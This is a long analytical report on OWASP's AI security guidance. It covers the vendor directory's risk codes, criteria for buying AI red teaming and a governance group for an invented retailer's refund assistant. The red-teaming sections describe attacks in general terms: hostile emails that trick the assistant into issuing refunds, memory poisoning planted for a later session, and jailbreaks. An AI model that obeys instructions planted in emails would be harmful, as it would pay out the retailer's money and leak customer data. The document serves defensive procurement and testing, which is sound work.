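A code on an entry can evidently mean that a tool prevents a risk, detects it, tests for it or provides information about it, so a buyer can't tell from the code which of these very different functions the tool performs. A product with all ten codes appears in every search by risk, so the buyer learns nothing from finding it in any particular one.

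The ten risks need different remedies, so a claim to cover them all is hard to believe without details. NeuralTrust's firewall for generative AI is listed with all ten of the 2025 codes, including data and model poisoning. According to its description, the product analyses interactions with the model to find anomalies and attack patterns. It might notice a poisoned model's strange answers, but it is hard to see how it could find the bad training data. Apex Security's product is listed with all ten codes from 2023 as well as all ten from 2025.

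Vendors have an incentive to claim more codes because each one puts the product in front of more buyers, and there is no sign that OWASP asks for proof. Careful vendors who claim only one risk will therefore appear in fewer results than careless ones who claim ten. In December, Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, carried only the 2023 code for prompt injection, even though its users can write tests for any failure they choose.

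Some large platforms may really have a feature for almost every risk. Trend Micro's *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* claims coverage of nine of the ten 2025 risks, but it names the component responsible for each. For prompt injection, it lists input and output filtering, validation and access control. This is still marketing, but a buyer can ask to see the named component stop a test email. The retailer's lead should ask any vendor with a long row of codes for a similar table, with an extra column showing whether each component prevents, detects, tests or reports.

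### What a search for LLM06 returns

In May 2026, all the risk codes the directory displayed came from the 2023 list, even though the 2025 edition had been out for 18 months. By early December, the directory had a mixture of 2023, 2025 and agentic codes, but no visible entries used the 2026 codes for LLM applications, which had been out for about four months.

A lead who searched the December entries for "LLM06" would have found nine products.

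| Products | Code | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| AIShield Watchtower, Aim AI Security Platform, Vulcan, Unstructured.io | LLM06:23 | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Veza Access Requests, NeuralTrust GAF, ForceAI's agent platform, ForceAI's AI DR and AI Monitor | LLM06:25 | Excessive agency |
| Apex Security AI | Both | Both |

Watchtower, for instance, scans models and notebooks (files in which data scientists write and run code) for problems such as exposed passwords. It is a sensible tool for preventing leaks, but it doesn't help stop an assistant from paying refunds. A lead working from the 2026 list would do even worse, because LLM06 now means unbounded consumption, and none of the nine tools is labeled LLM06 in that sense.

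The year on each code prevents this mistake if the year is right and the reader notices it. One entry suggests that the year may sometimes be wrong. In May, the directory listed SAIFE X RedTeam, a tool that attacks models with malicious prompts, under the 2023 versions of codes 1, 2, 3, 7 and 10. In December, it listed the tool under the 2025 versions of the same five numbers, although only code 1 means the same thing in both years. LLM07, for example, changed from insecure plugin design to system prompt leakage.

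The tool could conceivably cover both sets of risks, but it seems more likely that somebody updated the years without checking the meanings, or that the vendor had used the 2025 numbers all along and the directory had filed them under 2023. System prompt leakage suits a prompt-attack tool better than plugin design does. If the directory misfiled the codes, other 2023 codes could be wrong in the same way, and a buyer couldn't tell from the code alone.

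None of the seven agentic entries on display had the code ASI04:26, which stands for supply-chain vulnerabilities. Even NeuralTrust's Model Scanner, which checks models for tampering and is supposed to make model supply chains secure and auditable, lacked it, though it had the other nine agentic codes. The simplest explanation is that the option is missing from the form or the display. Until someone fixes it, a buyer who searches for ASI04 could wrongly conclude that nobody sells a product for this problem.

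For now, the safest method is to search by both the name of the risk and its code, and to read the descriptions, because a code may be loosely applied or missing. Veza's product has the 2025 code for excessive agency, which concerns what the model can reach, but its description is about giving staff temporary access to data and models during development. Spro, from Hrida AI, has no codes, although its description mentions both prompt injection and exposure of sensitive data.

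### Four editions in two years

The OWASP project's charter calls for quarterly updates to the landscape. OWASP published the first edition, *LLM and Generative AI Security Solutions Landscape* (2024), on 24 October 2024 and an update under the same title (2025) on 5 January 2025, ahead of schedule. The next two editions each took about seven months. *AI Security Solutions Landscape For LLM and Gen AI Apps Q2/Q3 2025* (2025) came out on 12 August 2025, and the Q2 2026 edition (2026) came out on 17 March 2026.

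In the longer gaps between editions, OWASP started a separate landscape for agentic AI in the third quarter of 2025 and published the long *Solutions Reference Guide* on 4 November. The guide extends the map by describing the life cycle and the security practices at each stage, but it carries the same label as the August edition, for the second and third quarters of 2025. A reader who found it at the end of that year would have had a new document with an older view of the market. The March 2026 release added a landscape for red teaming. The main editions also changed in form, and OWASP files the first two under guides and the later two under cheat sheets.

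According to AllMind AI, the project is moving to updates every six months. On that schedule, another edition was due in September 2026, but OWASP expanded the online directory that month instead. The latest edition listed on OWASP's *AI Security Solution Landscape* page is for the second quarter of 2026.

A slower schedule matters little if OWASP maintains the directory. The stages and tasks change slowly, so the retailer can still plan with the 2025 guide. Vendor lists go out of date much faster. OWASP can correct one directory entry without waiting for the other 169, though it has not yet made full use of this advantage.

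### Duplicates, labels and new owners

The May directory repeated many products, mostly on purpose, because it listed a product once under each of its stages. Palo Alto Networks' posture-management tool, for example, appeared seven times. Counting rows would therefore overstate the number of products, and counting every repeat would overstate the number of accidental duplicates.

Some entries do seem to be real duplicates. In December, ForceAI's monitoring product had two entries with slightly different names and almost identical descriptions. One placed it at the Monitor stage with six risk codes, and the other at the Govern stage with five. The entries shared only three codes, and only the first included excessive agency, the lead's main worry, so the lead could reach different conclusions about the product depending on which entry they opened.

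Infotect Security's web scanner also appears to have had two entries in May, one labelled open source and the other commercial. OWASP's *Ethical Compliance* page, which collects products for one security task, spells the scanner's name with an extra "s", which suggests that someone may have submitted it twice. A company can offer both versions of a product, so the two labels aren't necessarily an error. Noma Security's open-source label in the same month is more doubtful, because the entry describes a full suite of security products and has none of the project statistics that open-source entries often include. These labels matter to a retailer with a small budget, whose lead may filter by "open source" first.

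OWASP's pages also use some outdated company names. In March 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that larger companies had bought five of its former sponsors, but months later its pages still showed all five under their old names.

| Company | Buyer | How OWASP's pages showed it later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Separate directory entries in May and December |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | Six directory entries under its own name in May |
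| Lakera | Check Point | Own directory entry and sponsor profile in May |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Own sponsor profile in May |
| SPLX | Zscaler | Own sponsor profile in May |

A product can keep its old brand after a takeover, so these listings weren't necessarily wrong. But a buyer needs to know who will sign the contract, who will receive the data and whether the product will still be sold separately. In December the directory listed CalypsoAI's platform, which includes red teaming, alongside F5's own AI red-teaming product. A buyer who contacted both for competing quotes could end up negotiating with F5 for both products.

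OWASP's sponsorship terms are stricter about takeovers. If a sponsor is acquired, the new owner has 60 days to notify the project and pay any higher fee its size requires, according to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* page. A similar rule for directory entries, along with the date somebody last checked each one, would fix much of this.

### Sponsors and neutrality

OWASP's *Sponsorship Comittment* page lists annual sponsorship fees from $7,500 for a small start-up at the silver level to $35,000 for a large company at the gold level. Benefits include the sponsor's logo in every document the project produces, joint webinars and access to the project's media partners. OWASP (2024) named eleven companies when it launched the program. At least six of them had products in the directory in May 2026.

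Some of the people on the project also work for security vendors. Steve Wilson, who sits on its board, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. OWASP's *Core Team Member* page includes Kyriakos Lambros, who directs AI standards and governance at Zenity, the agent-security vendor. This is normal in security, where most experts work for vendors. But it gives vendors influence over the guidance that their customers rarely have, since a retailer, for example, is unlikely to pay its security lead to attend working groups.

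OWASP replies that anyone can contribute, that the project's research is peer reviewed, and that sponsorship has no effect on governance. OWASP's *Becoming a Project Contributor* page confirms that contributors don't have to be members. The foundation's conflict-of-interest policy, adopted in September 2024, applies to all participants. However, OWASP's *Project Governance* page gives the board the power to approve budgets and represent the project to sponsors, and the existing board and core management team elect board members, so contributing does not by itself give someone a vote.

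The directory shows little sign that sponsors buy better entries. Of the nine tools with all ten codes in May, only two came from the original eleven sponsors, Securiti and Lakera. Lasso Security, another original sponsor, had claimed just two risks for its gateway. Exaggerated coverage seems to come from letting vendors describe their own tools, whether or not they pay.

The categories are a stronger concern, because whoever decides that a life cycle needs a certain task, or that "LLM firewall" is a product type, helps create demand for products that fit. Fujitsu, a sponsor that also contributes to the guidance, said in OWASP's March release that it uses the project's mappings to develop its own scanning products. OWASP suggested that the five takeovers showed how its frameworks had shaped the AI security market. If so, it matters a good deal who writes those frameworks. Open review can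 catch a false statement but is much less likely to catch a missing category that no vendor had a reason to propose, such as removing permissions.

OWASP could list contributors' employers beside each part of the guidance, which would help readers judge this. In the directory, it could show who submitted each entry and what evidence supported each code. OWASP could make both changes and keep its sponsors.

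Customers can also easily miss the disclaimer about endorsement. OWASP's 2024 launch announcement included praise from an executive at Aqua Security, a listed vendor, for the guide's "innovative solutions that best address these needs". Three days after the January 2025 edition, Mindgard (2025) said in a press release that the guide had "recognized" the company. When a salesperson shows the retailer's lead a slide with OWASP's name on it, the lead should ask whether the name refers to a test, a sponsorship or a form the vendor filled in.

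## OWASP guidance on buying AI red teaming

Red teaming is hard to buy from a directory because customers can't easily judge the work even after paying for it. If a firewall holds up genuine emails, customer service will soon complain. But if a red team finds nothing serious, the AI system may be safe or the team may have tested it badly, and the two reports would look much alike. In 2026 OWASP published criteria for judging AI red teaming vendors, along with a map of the market and a taxonomy of what vendors can do.

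### What the retailer would be buying

An AI red team tests whether an attacker can make a system act against its own constraints, according to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming*, while a conventional red team tests whether an attacker can get into the system. AI red teams look for prompt injection, leaks of confidential data, excessive agency and jailbreaks, in which someone talks a model out of its safety rules.

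Services sold as AI red teaming vary a great deal. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an analysis of earlier practice, found differences in what people tested, who did the testing, what resources they had, and which decisions followed. The stated purpose was often vague. The name also varies by country. The German security-testing firm usd notes in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) that German-speaking buyers would usually call these services penetration tests.

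A low-priced vendor sends the model a library of known jailbreak prompts and counts how many work. This is a reasonable first check, but the retailer can do it for free. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten open-source tools, including NVIDIA's garak, which probes models for jailbreaks, injection and leaks. A stock library also contains nothing about the retailer's refund rules or order database, which a thief would study first.

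*AI Red Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the problem using the example of a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks are useful for testing the building's doors, but they could make employees suspicious and spoil a test of whether a stranger can talk his way in. If the team's tools don't match the bank's priorities, the bank may have a false sense of security.

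### Three documents for one purchase

OWASP's *Solutions Landscape – Red Teaming Taxonomy* sets out the capabilities a buyer might need at each stage of an application's life. It covers red teaming (attack), blue teaming (defence) and purple teaming (both together), and separates each capability from the way a product delivers it. For example, the retailer needs someone to send the assistant hostile emails and record which refunds it requests. A consultant could do this by hand, or a platform could do it automatically. A lead who has written down the need first can compare the two.

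OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape For AI and Agentic Red Teaming Q2 2026* (2026), dated 9 April, maps tools to those stages. *The OWASP AI Red Teaming Landscape* (Dror, 2026), a post from the vendor Lasso Security, describes the work at each stage. During planning, the team turns possible attacks into scenarios to run later, so that it can trace each risk to a control. Testers then feed in bad data while the model is being adapted, attack the application before release, and keep probing it once it is live.

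OWASP (2026) published the third document, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, on 4 February. It helps the lead choose between vendors once they have a shortlist. It came out before the landscape and from a different OWASP group, so the documents weren't planned as a sequence, but a lead can still use them as one, starting with the taxonomy.

The landscape has the same weaknesses as the general product directory, and ownership in this market changes just as quickly. By November 2026, Promptfoo was part of OpenAI, Enkrypt AI belonged to Anaconda, and CrowdStrike had announced a deal to buy Dreadnode, according to Agent Security Index. If the retailer's assistant runs on an OpenAI model, the lead may want at least one test by a company that OpenAI doesn't own. Prices are also hard to compare because only Enkrypt AI, of the six commercial vendors on the site's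 list, publishes them.

The landscape also raises the question of how often to test. Modalavalasa (2026), in *Three Landscapes, One Security Shift*, argues that testing an agent once a quarter means testing a version that no longer exists, because its tools and data keep changing. Modalavalasa works for Straiker, which sells continuous testing. The point about change is sound, but that doesn't mean every company needs continuous testing. A retailer with one assistant could rerun its tests whenever it changes the model, the tools or the refund rules, and also on a fixed date in case a supplier has made an unannounced change.

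### What OWASP asks of a vendor

OWASP sets different demands for simple and advanced systems. The table follows Help Net Security's February 2026 account, *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*.

| | Simple systems | Advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Customer chatbots, HR and IT assistants, systems that answer from internal documents | Agents that call tools, groups of agents, systems built on MCP (a standard for connecting models to tools) |
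| What the vendor should test | Long hostile conversations, false personas, interference with the documents a model retrieves | Misuse of tools and permissions, poisoned memory, one agent corrupting another |
| What the vendor should measure | How often jailbreaks succeed, how often attacks pass the guardrails, how often the model invents answers, how serious the leaks are | How often agents make mistaken or unsafe tool calls, how often corruption spreads between agents |

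For advanced systems, the vendor also has to track what an agent remembers across sessions. An attacker could plant an instruction in one session that takes effect only in a later one, and a tester who starts afresh with every prompt would miss it.

usd considers the division into simple and advanced too broad, because even a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other systems. The retailer's assistant shows the difficulty. While it only drafts replies, it looks like a simple workflow assistant, yet it already calls a tool to look up orders. The lead would do better to list everything the assistant can read and do, and ask the vendor to test each item.

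That list is the start of a threat model, and OWASP expects vendors to work from realistic ones. According to usd's summary, a professional test plays out scenarios with different roles, intentions and information flows, and the vendor can explain its method with concrete examples. Before signing, a retailer could ask each bidder to describe how a dishonest customer might try to profit from the assistant, since a vendor who replies with a list of jailbreak categories hasn't thought about the retailer's business.

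OWASP wants vendors to repeat their attempts and make their results reproducible, because models can respond differently to the same input. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. If the attempts are independent, 50 of them have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and 150 have about a 95 per cent chance. An attacker can send 150 emails for almost nothing, so a vendor who tries each attack only once can miss weaknesses that a real attacker would probably find.

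OWASP's signs of a good vendor include new findings from tests built for the customer's system and human checks of the most serious findings. The vendor's report should connect each technical failure to its effect on the business. "The assistant paid a £40 refund on an order that was never placed" is more useful to a finance director than a severity score of 8.7. OWASP also warns against such scores when the vendor won't explain how it calculated them.

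The warning signs, which are easier to spot, include stock jailbreaks presented as original work, promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that check a model's text output but not its actions.

For tooling, OWASP asks for tests that can run automatically when developers change the software, a safe environment for testing destructive actions, and logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step. Buyers should also find out how long the vendor keeps their data, who can see it, and whether it goes to an outside model provider. These questions deserve more attention than they usually get, because a successful red team will hold the customer's secrets and a record of how to extract them.

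### Two proposals for the refund assistant

Suppose the retailer wants the assistant tested before letting it issue refunds, and receives proposals from two vendors. The vendors and figures are invented.

| | Platform, £9,000 a year | Consultancy, £28,000 once |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12,000 stored prompts, "complete OWASP coverage" | Scenarios written around the retailer's emails, orders and refunds |
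| What it records | The assistant's replies | Replies, order look-ups and refund requests |
| Repetition | One run per prompt | 50 runs per scenario |
| Memory | Starts afresh each time | Follows one sender over several days |
| Results | A safety score out of 100 | Success rates, full logs, findings checked by a tester |
| Retesting | Automatic after every change | One retest within 60 days |
| Customer data | Stays on the retailer's servers | Goes to an outside model provider |

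The criteria rule out the platform as the main test. It has several of the warning signs, and the decisive one is that it checks only the assistant's replies. If the assistant wrote a polite refusal but still sent a refund request to the payment system, the platform would record a pass, and running more prompts wouldn't detect the request.

Suppose the platform's salesperson says that testing of tool calls will arrive in the spring. Zeltser, who helps maintain a separate catalogue of AI security products, advises buyers in *Five Questions to Answer Before Buying an AI Security Product* (2026) to respond to such promises by asking for a delivery timeline, documentation and customers they can talk to. He also suggests checking whether the company already owns the capability. In this example the company partly does, because the free tools can also send stock prompts.

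The consultancy still has three weaknesses. It does badly on data, although the retailer can largely solve that by filling the test system with invented customers. Its 50 runs would miss the 2 per cent attack about a third of the time, so the lead should ask for more runs of the scenarios that could cost the most. Its report will also start to go out of date the first time a developer changes the assistant. The lead could ask the consultancy for scenarios that the retailer's own developers can rerun, which may be more useful than a second report.

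The lead could also check both proposals against the eight phases in OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026), which run from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and remediation. Neither vendor has offered to help with remediation, so the retailer needs to reserve some developers' time for repairs. A test in the week before launch would leave no time for them.

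According to usd, OWASP's criteria also lack a view of the whole system, including the websites, permissions and back-end services around the AI. An earlier OWASP guide is broader and covers the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and behaviour in operation, according to OWASP's *Red Teaming* page. The retailer could use those four areas to set the scope, and require the vendor to list whatever it didn't test. Otherwise the consultancy might spend three weeks on emails and miss that the payment system accepts refund requests from anyone on the office network.

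The retailer has to decide whether the test is worth £28,000. If the payment system caps refunds at £50 each and £500 a day, a thief who goes unnoticed for a week can take £3,500. Protecting customer data is probably a better reason to pay for the test. But if the order database returns only the sender's own orders, that risk is smaller too, and a few days spent trying to get past the refund caps and the order restriction might be enough. The retailer should therefore set these limits before asking for quotes, because vendors will base their prices on the assistant the retailer shows them.

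The lead would learn more from a short trial than from either proposal. Zeltser recommends a proof of concept before relying on a young product with little public evidence, and the retailer could make its trial more informative by planting faults in a copy of the assistant. For instance, it could let the assistant look up any customer's order and give each vendor two days to find the problem. With only one fault, the result would depend too much on luck, but four or five would begin to show whether a vendor tests carefully or just sells well.

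### Evidence and authorship

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether buyers who use OWASP's criteria choose better vendors. Researchers could adapt the planted-fault trial to run one. They would give a dozen vendors the same faulty assistant and record what each finds. They would then ask two groups of buyers, only one of them using the criteria, to rank the vendors from their proposals alone, and see which group's ranking better matched the vendors' results.

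Some of the criteria hardly need such a trial. A vendor who never looks at tool calls can't find faults in them. It is much less obvious that vendors who offer automatic integration or reports written for executives find more faults. Vendors can also read the criteria and easily add phrases such as "multi-turn" and "human-verified" to a brochure. The list will probably become less useful for telling vendors apart as more of them learn it, so buyers should ask for logs and sample findings.

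Vendors take part in the wider project. Besides Fujitsu, NeuralTrust and Capsule Security described themselves as contributors in OWASP's March 2026 announcement. Modalavalasa calls himself an active contributor, and he notes in his post that Straiker appears in all three landscapes OWASP published that spring. This doesn't establish who wrote the vendor criteria, and OWASP named no authors for them in the announcement or its online summary. Buyers should look for contributors' names and employers in the document itself.

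Commercial interests are easier to see in what vendors have written about the documents. Straiker and Lasso, which sell automated testing, both concluded from the landscape that companies need to test continuously. usd, which sells human testing, thinks OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence. That seems a little harsh, since OWASP expects people to verify serious findings, but usd is right that an off-the-shelf tool won't produce an attack based on the retailer's refund rules. The lead can use the best of both arguments by paying people to devise the attacks and using software to repeat them.

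## The OWASP guide to an AI security center of excellence

When a red team reports that the assistant refunded an order nobody placed, someone at the retailer has to decide whether to launch, repair or drop the assistant. If the company hasn't agreed beforehand who decides, the decision will probably fall to the sales department. OWASP's 2024 guide describes a standing group for such decisions. OWASP has since added two tools for much the same readers, one for ranking threats and one for deciding how much freedom an agent should have.

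### The group OWASP describes

OWASP's *LLM and Generative AI Security Center of Excellence Guide* is for chief information security officers (CISOs), their teams and the leaders of other departments. The center of excellence includes the security, legal, data science and operations teams, as well as end users, who are the easiest to leave out. At the retailer, the end users are the customer-service staff who will work with the assistant all day and know what customers write about.

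When OWASP announced the guide, it said the guide should help companies draw up security rules specific to generative AI, get departments to talk to each other, find and reduce risks in line with the company's wider goals, and train staff. In its October press release, OWASP (2024) mentioned enforcing policies as well as writing them.

Enforcing the center's policies is the hard part. Casey Bleeker, who runs the AI security company SurePath AI, argues in Security Boulevard's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM and new tooling guidance targets GenAI security* (2024) that a company first has to settle what the center will define, how it will measure compliance, and whether its teams have the right tools and people. The retailer might want to forbid staff from pasting customer emails into public chatbots, but it can't enforce that rule if it can't see what they paste. It could enforce a narrower rule that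 no AI tool gets a login to the mailbox without approval, because the IT department creates the logins.

The retailer could also use Bleeker's questions to judge whether the group is working. It could count the AI tools that have mailbox access without the group's approval, and the days between a proposal and a decision. A director would learn much more from these counts than from the number of policies written or employees trained, though the latter would be easier to report.

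Before the guide appeared, the World Economic Forum (2023) reported that many organisations already had a group like this for generative AI, usually a steering committee or working group that met regularly. OWASP wrote the guide partly to improve such groups. Eight months earlier, *LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist* (Dunn, 2024) had given OWASP's readers a list of things to check. A company can work through a checklist once and stop, but a standing group can respond to later changes, such as a supplier changing its model.

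### The refund assistant's route through the group

Suppose the retailer sets up a group of six people who meet every two weeks: the security lead, a lawyer, a data scientist, an operations manager, the head of customer service and the finance director. The finance director is there because someone has to accept the remaining risk. Jason Soroko of Sectigo, a company that sells digital certificates, told Security Boulevard that a good center includes executives who own the company's risk. The retailer could divide the decisions as follows.

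| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Sales describes on one page what the assistant will read and do | The head of customer service, who agrees to own the assistant or turns it down |
| Risk review | The group scores what could go wrong | The security lead, except on personal data, where the lawyer decides |
| Choice of controls | The group picks safeguards for the highest scores | The security lead, but customer service must agree to anything that changes its daily work |
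| Approval | The group reads the red team's report and lists the risks that remain | The finance director, who signs or refuses |
| Later review | The group looks again after 90 days, and whenever the model, tools or refund rules change | The owner can remove a permission at once, but only the full group can add one |

OWASP has since published the Threat Defense COMPASS, a Google Sheet that suits the risk review and gathers threats, vulnerabilities and defences into one dashboard. The instructions are in OWASP's *Threat Defense COMPASS RunBook* (2025), and there is a training video by Sandy Dunn, who also drafted the checklist. Teams score the impact and likelihood of each threat from 1 to 5 and can adapt the scoring to their own risk tolerance, according to Elevate Consult's *OWASP GenAI Security Understanding the Threat Defense COMPASS 1.0 Framework*.

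In this invented example, the retailer multiplies the two numbers. The security lead fills in the sheet alone before the meeting, and then the group revises it.

| What could go wrong | Lead's score | Group's score | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email tricks the assistant into paying a refund | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Finance: the payment system already caps refunds at £500 a day |
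| The assistant reveals another customer's order | 3 × 3 = 9 | 5 × 3 = 15 | Legal: the company might have to notify the regulator |
| The assistant invents a returns policy | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Customer service: forty people a day ask about returns |

The group asks the developers to restrict order look-ups to the sender's own orders, and to have the assistant quote approved text on returns instead of writing its own. Both changes are cheap, and the second might never have come up if customer service had not been part of the group. Working alone, the lead would probably have spent the budget on a product that filters hostile emails.

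The multiplied scores shouldn't be trusted much, because a disaster that almost never happens (5 × 1) gets the same score as a nuisance that happens every day (1 × 5), although the two need quite different controls. Members should also write down their scores before hearing anyone else's, so that the finance director's guess doesn't influence everyone else's.

Then the group argues about approvals. The lead wants an employee to approve every refund. The head of customer service points out that only two people work at weekends, so customers would wait until Monday for a £6 refund. The group agrees to require approval only for refunds above £20. At this step, a larger company might start from a published control catalogue and remove the controls that don't apply.

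The finance director signs in March. In October the sales department asks to let the assistant change delivery addresses. This is a new permission, so the request has to go back to the group. The second risk review shows that the refund caps don't help, because an attacker could get a £900 television by redirecting one parcel. The group refuses until the order system can confirm each change with the customer through a separate channel.

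COMPASS therefore adds to the 2024 guide a worksheet that the group can fill in when it meets. It can also cover tools already in use, such as Microsoft Copilot, and outside attackers who use AI. The retailer's group may find that its most urgent problem is a tool nobody proposed to it.

### How much freedom an agent should have

The second tool, the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, came out in June 2026 as part of OWASP's report on the state of agentic AI security and governance. *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* is a later version of that report. A company places each of its AI systems on one scale and its own governance on another, then checks whether the two match. Poireault gives the six tiers of the first scale, and the table adds examples from the retailer.

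| Tier | Meaning | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| AT0 | Shadow AI, which staff use without the company's knowledge or approval | An employee connects a personal chatbot account to work email |
| AT1 | An assistant that its vendor fully controls | A "suggest a reply" button in the email program |
| AT2 | An AI platform that uses the company's data but can't run arbitrary code | A help-desk service that answers from the returns policy |
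| AT3 | An agent that an employee sets up with little or no code, acting on real data | A flow that sorts complaints and updates orders |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code | A developer's coding agent |
| AT5 | An agent the company built, controlling its identity, tools and limits | The refund assistant |

The governance scale has four levels. At level 0 the company hasn't recognised that agents bring risks of their own. At level 1 it runs pilots without defined limits on what the agents may do, and no specific person is accountable. Level 2 requires written policies, a human in the loop for high-impact decisions, and cross-departmental governance with a named owner, though monitoring is only periodic. At level 3 the company monitors its agents in real time, can pause them with a kill switch, and enforces its policies automatically through software.

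A center of excellence like the retailer's fits level 2. The framework helps an organization notice when a good committee is no longer enough, which the 2024 guide could hardly have done. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led the report, said that agents operate at machine speed and need equally fast monitoring. Without the daily cap, an assistant tricked into paying one £40 refund a minute would pay out £57,600 in 24 hours, and the group might not meet for another twelve days.

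Fogel's chart marks combinations of the two scales in green, yellow or red, and the advice is to stay out of the red. A company whose governance falls short can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough. For a retailer, the second option is usually much cheaper. The assistant can prepare each refund and leave an employee to issue it. The £500 cap is also a control that works at machine speed and needs no dashboard. It doesn't limit data leaks, so the retailer would still want an automatic limit on how many orders the assistant can look up in an hour.

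The tiers mostly describe who built a system and who controls it, not how dangerous it is, so a refund assistant with a £50 limit sits a tier above a coding agent that might be able to delete the order database. Shadow AI is in the bottom tier, although it may be the most dangerous because nobody has checked its permissions. The retailer's group should use the tiers to check whether its oversight suits a system, and something like COMPASS to estimate how much harm the system could do.

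Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, calls the framework the clearest picture of its kind but objects that it doesn't record who verified a company's claims. A company that rates itself at level 3 on its own staff's word occupies the same cell as one that does so after an independent attack on its systems. Saleme proposes a third scale for the type of evidence, running from reading the documentation to repeated hostile tests. For example, if a tester sends a £60 refund request and the payment system returns an error, the error shows how the system answers requests. The tester has to check the account afterwards to show that no money moved.

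The criticism is fair, and a company can address it without waiting for OWASP. The retailer could add a column to its records showing who last tested each control, how, and when. An entry such as "Kill switch: operations manager, switched off the live assistant, 14 June" is much better evidence than a tick.

### For and against a central group

The best reason for a central group is that few companies have many people who understand both language models and security. If the retailer has one such person, every department should be able to consult them. MJ Kaufmann, an author and instructor at O'Reilly Media, told Security Boulevard that a center can be more effective because it draws on several fields, and the returns policy in the example supports this.

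A group can also keep decisions consistent. Without one, marketing might give its chatbot the full customer file in the same month that legal stops customer service from doing the same. SecureWorld puts alignment first on a checklist of purposes for such centers, arguing that institutional knowledge can keep a company working toward a common goal only when change is slow.

Somebody also has to read all the guidance. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) warn in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* that useful work can easily get lost in the mass of AI efforts. Their guide names the teams likely to carry out each step, which would help a new group divide its work. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads OWASP's agentic initiative, admitted in June that there is "a cognitive tax on us giving you stuff again and again". Most departments won't read all the guidance if each has to do it separately, so it helps to have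 one person read it for the whole company.

Bleeker argues that the same shortage of expertise prevents most organisations from staffing a center, so they should treat OWASP's recommendation as an aspiration that is a few years away. He asks whether the CISO is now responsible for data scientists' work with technology the CISO has never dealt with, and whether the legal department has to define every approved use when the company can't monitor any of them. Bleeker sells a product for securing companies' use of AI, so he has a reason to stress missing tools. He was also speaking in 2024, and more people understand the technology now. His question about scope is still open, and the retailer's table of decisions is an attempt to answer it.

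Delay is a serious objection because it creates a security risk. If departments send the group twelve proposals a month and it can review eight, 24 will be waiting after half a year. Employees who get tired of waiting will use their own accounts, and the company can't inspect an assistant it doesn't know about. Sotiropoulos regards "people hiding and not doing AI" as a vulnerability. The usual remedy is to sort requests by what the system can reach. One member could approve a tool within a day if it only rewrites product descriptions and has no access to customer data.

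Iftach Ian Amit, founder of the cloud-security company Gomboc.ai, expects a center to make adoption faster. That could happen if the center supplies reusable parts as well as decisions. Once the retailer has a payment interface with built-in caps, the next team that wants an agent to handle money can use it and skip most of the argument.

The group's distance from the product teams is harder to fix. The group sees a one-page proposal for an assistant, while the developers know that it logs in with an old account that can open every mailbox. *Secure AI Adoption and Governance* describes OWASP's governance initiative as "built by CISOs for CISOs and practitioners", and a group built the same way might easily approve a design the developers have already dropped. Inviting a developer from each project to that project's review would help more than a longer proposal form.

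Kaufmann thinks the guidance works for larger, well-funded organisations, but that many others have neither the resources for a center nor enough AI to justify one. If the retailer's six members met for two hours every two weeks, the meetings would take 312 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's time, not counting the time spent reading proposals. That seems reasonable for a company with several AI projects and a customer database. For a firm of twenty people with one chatbot, it makes more sense for the owner, whoever looks after the computers and an outside lawyer to spend an afternoon on AI security and set a date for the next meeting.

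On balance, the mid-sized retailer should have a small group that reviews only systems that can access customer data or take actions. This limit would avoid most of the delay while keeping most of the benefit, which comes from a few decisions about permissions.

### Endorsements and actual users

OWASP's October 2024 press release includes thirteen endorsements, mainly from companies that sell AI or security products. Most of them praise the Top 10. Only Kristian Kamber, then chief executive of the AI security company SPLX, specifically endorsed the center-of-excellence guide. OWASP also displays his endorsement on a separate page. Kamber praised the guide for "offering proven best practices", but the guide was new, and he did not mention any company that had set up a center with it.

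The practitioners in Security Boulevard's article are more informative because some of them disagree, but they too were commenting on a new publication. J. Stephen Kowski of SlashNext, a security vendor, found the guidance very practical and expected the biggest challenge to be coordinating departments while keeping up with new threats. Sean Wright, head of application security at the fraud-prevention company Featurespace, valued a way to adapt as regulations shift, but neither he nor Kowski described using the guide.

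Microsoft has documented a similar arrangement. *Empowering our employees with generative AI while keeping the company secure* describes how its engineers, lawyers, and compliance, security and privacy staff review generative AI features against company standards before employees get them. Microsoft doesn't credit OWASP for this, and it has far more specialists than a retailer could hire. Its account is evidence that a large company can run such a review, but not that the guide helped anyone set one up.

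No organisation seems to have publicly credited the guide with the design of its group. Some may well have used it without saying so, since companies rarely publish committee records. Surveys of who owns AI risk can't show whether the guide had an effect, because many companies had such groups before OWASP wrote about them. More convincing evidence would be a company that published its group's charter, showed which parts came from the guide, and listed a few decisions that changed as a result.

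### What has aged since 2024

OWASP doesn't appear to have revised the guide. In July 2026, its *AI Security Governance & Adoption Initiative* page listed the original guide below COMPASS and its RunBook, with no newer edition. The governance checklist, by contrast, is now at version 1.1 and has French and Japanese translations. OWASP still lists the guide in the project's charter as a resource for building governance programs, so a newcomer could reasonably take it for current advice.

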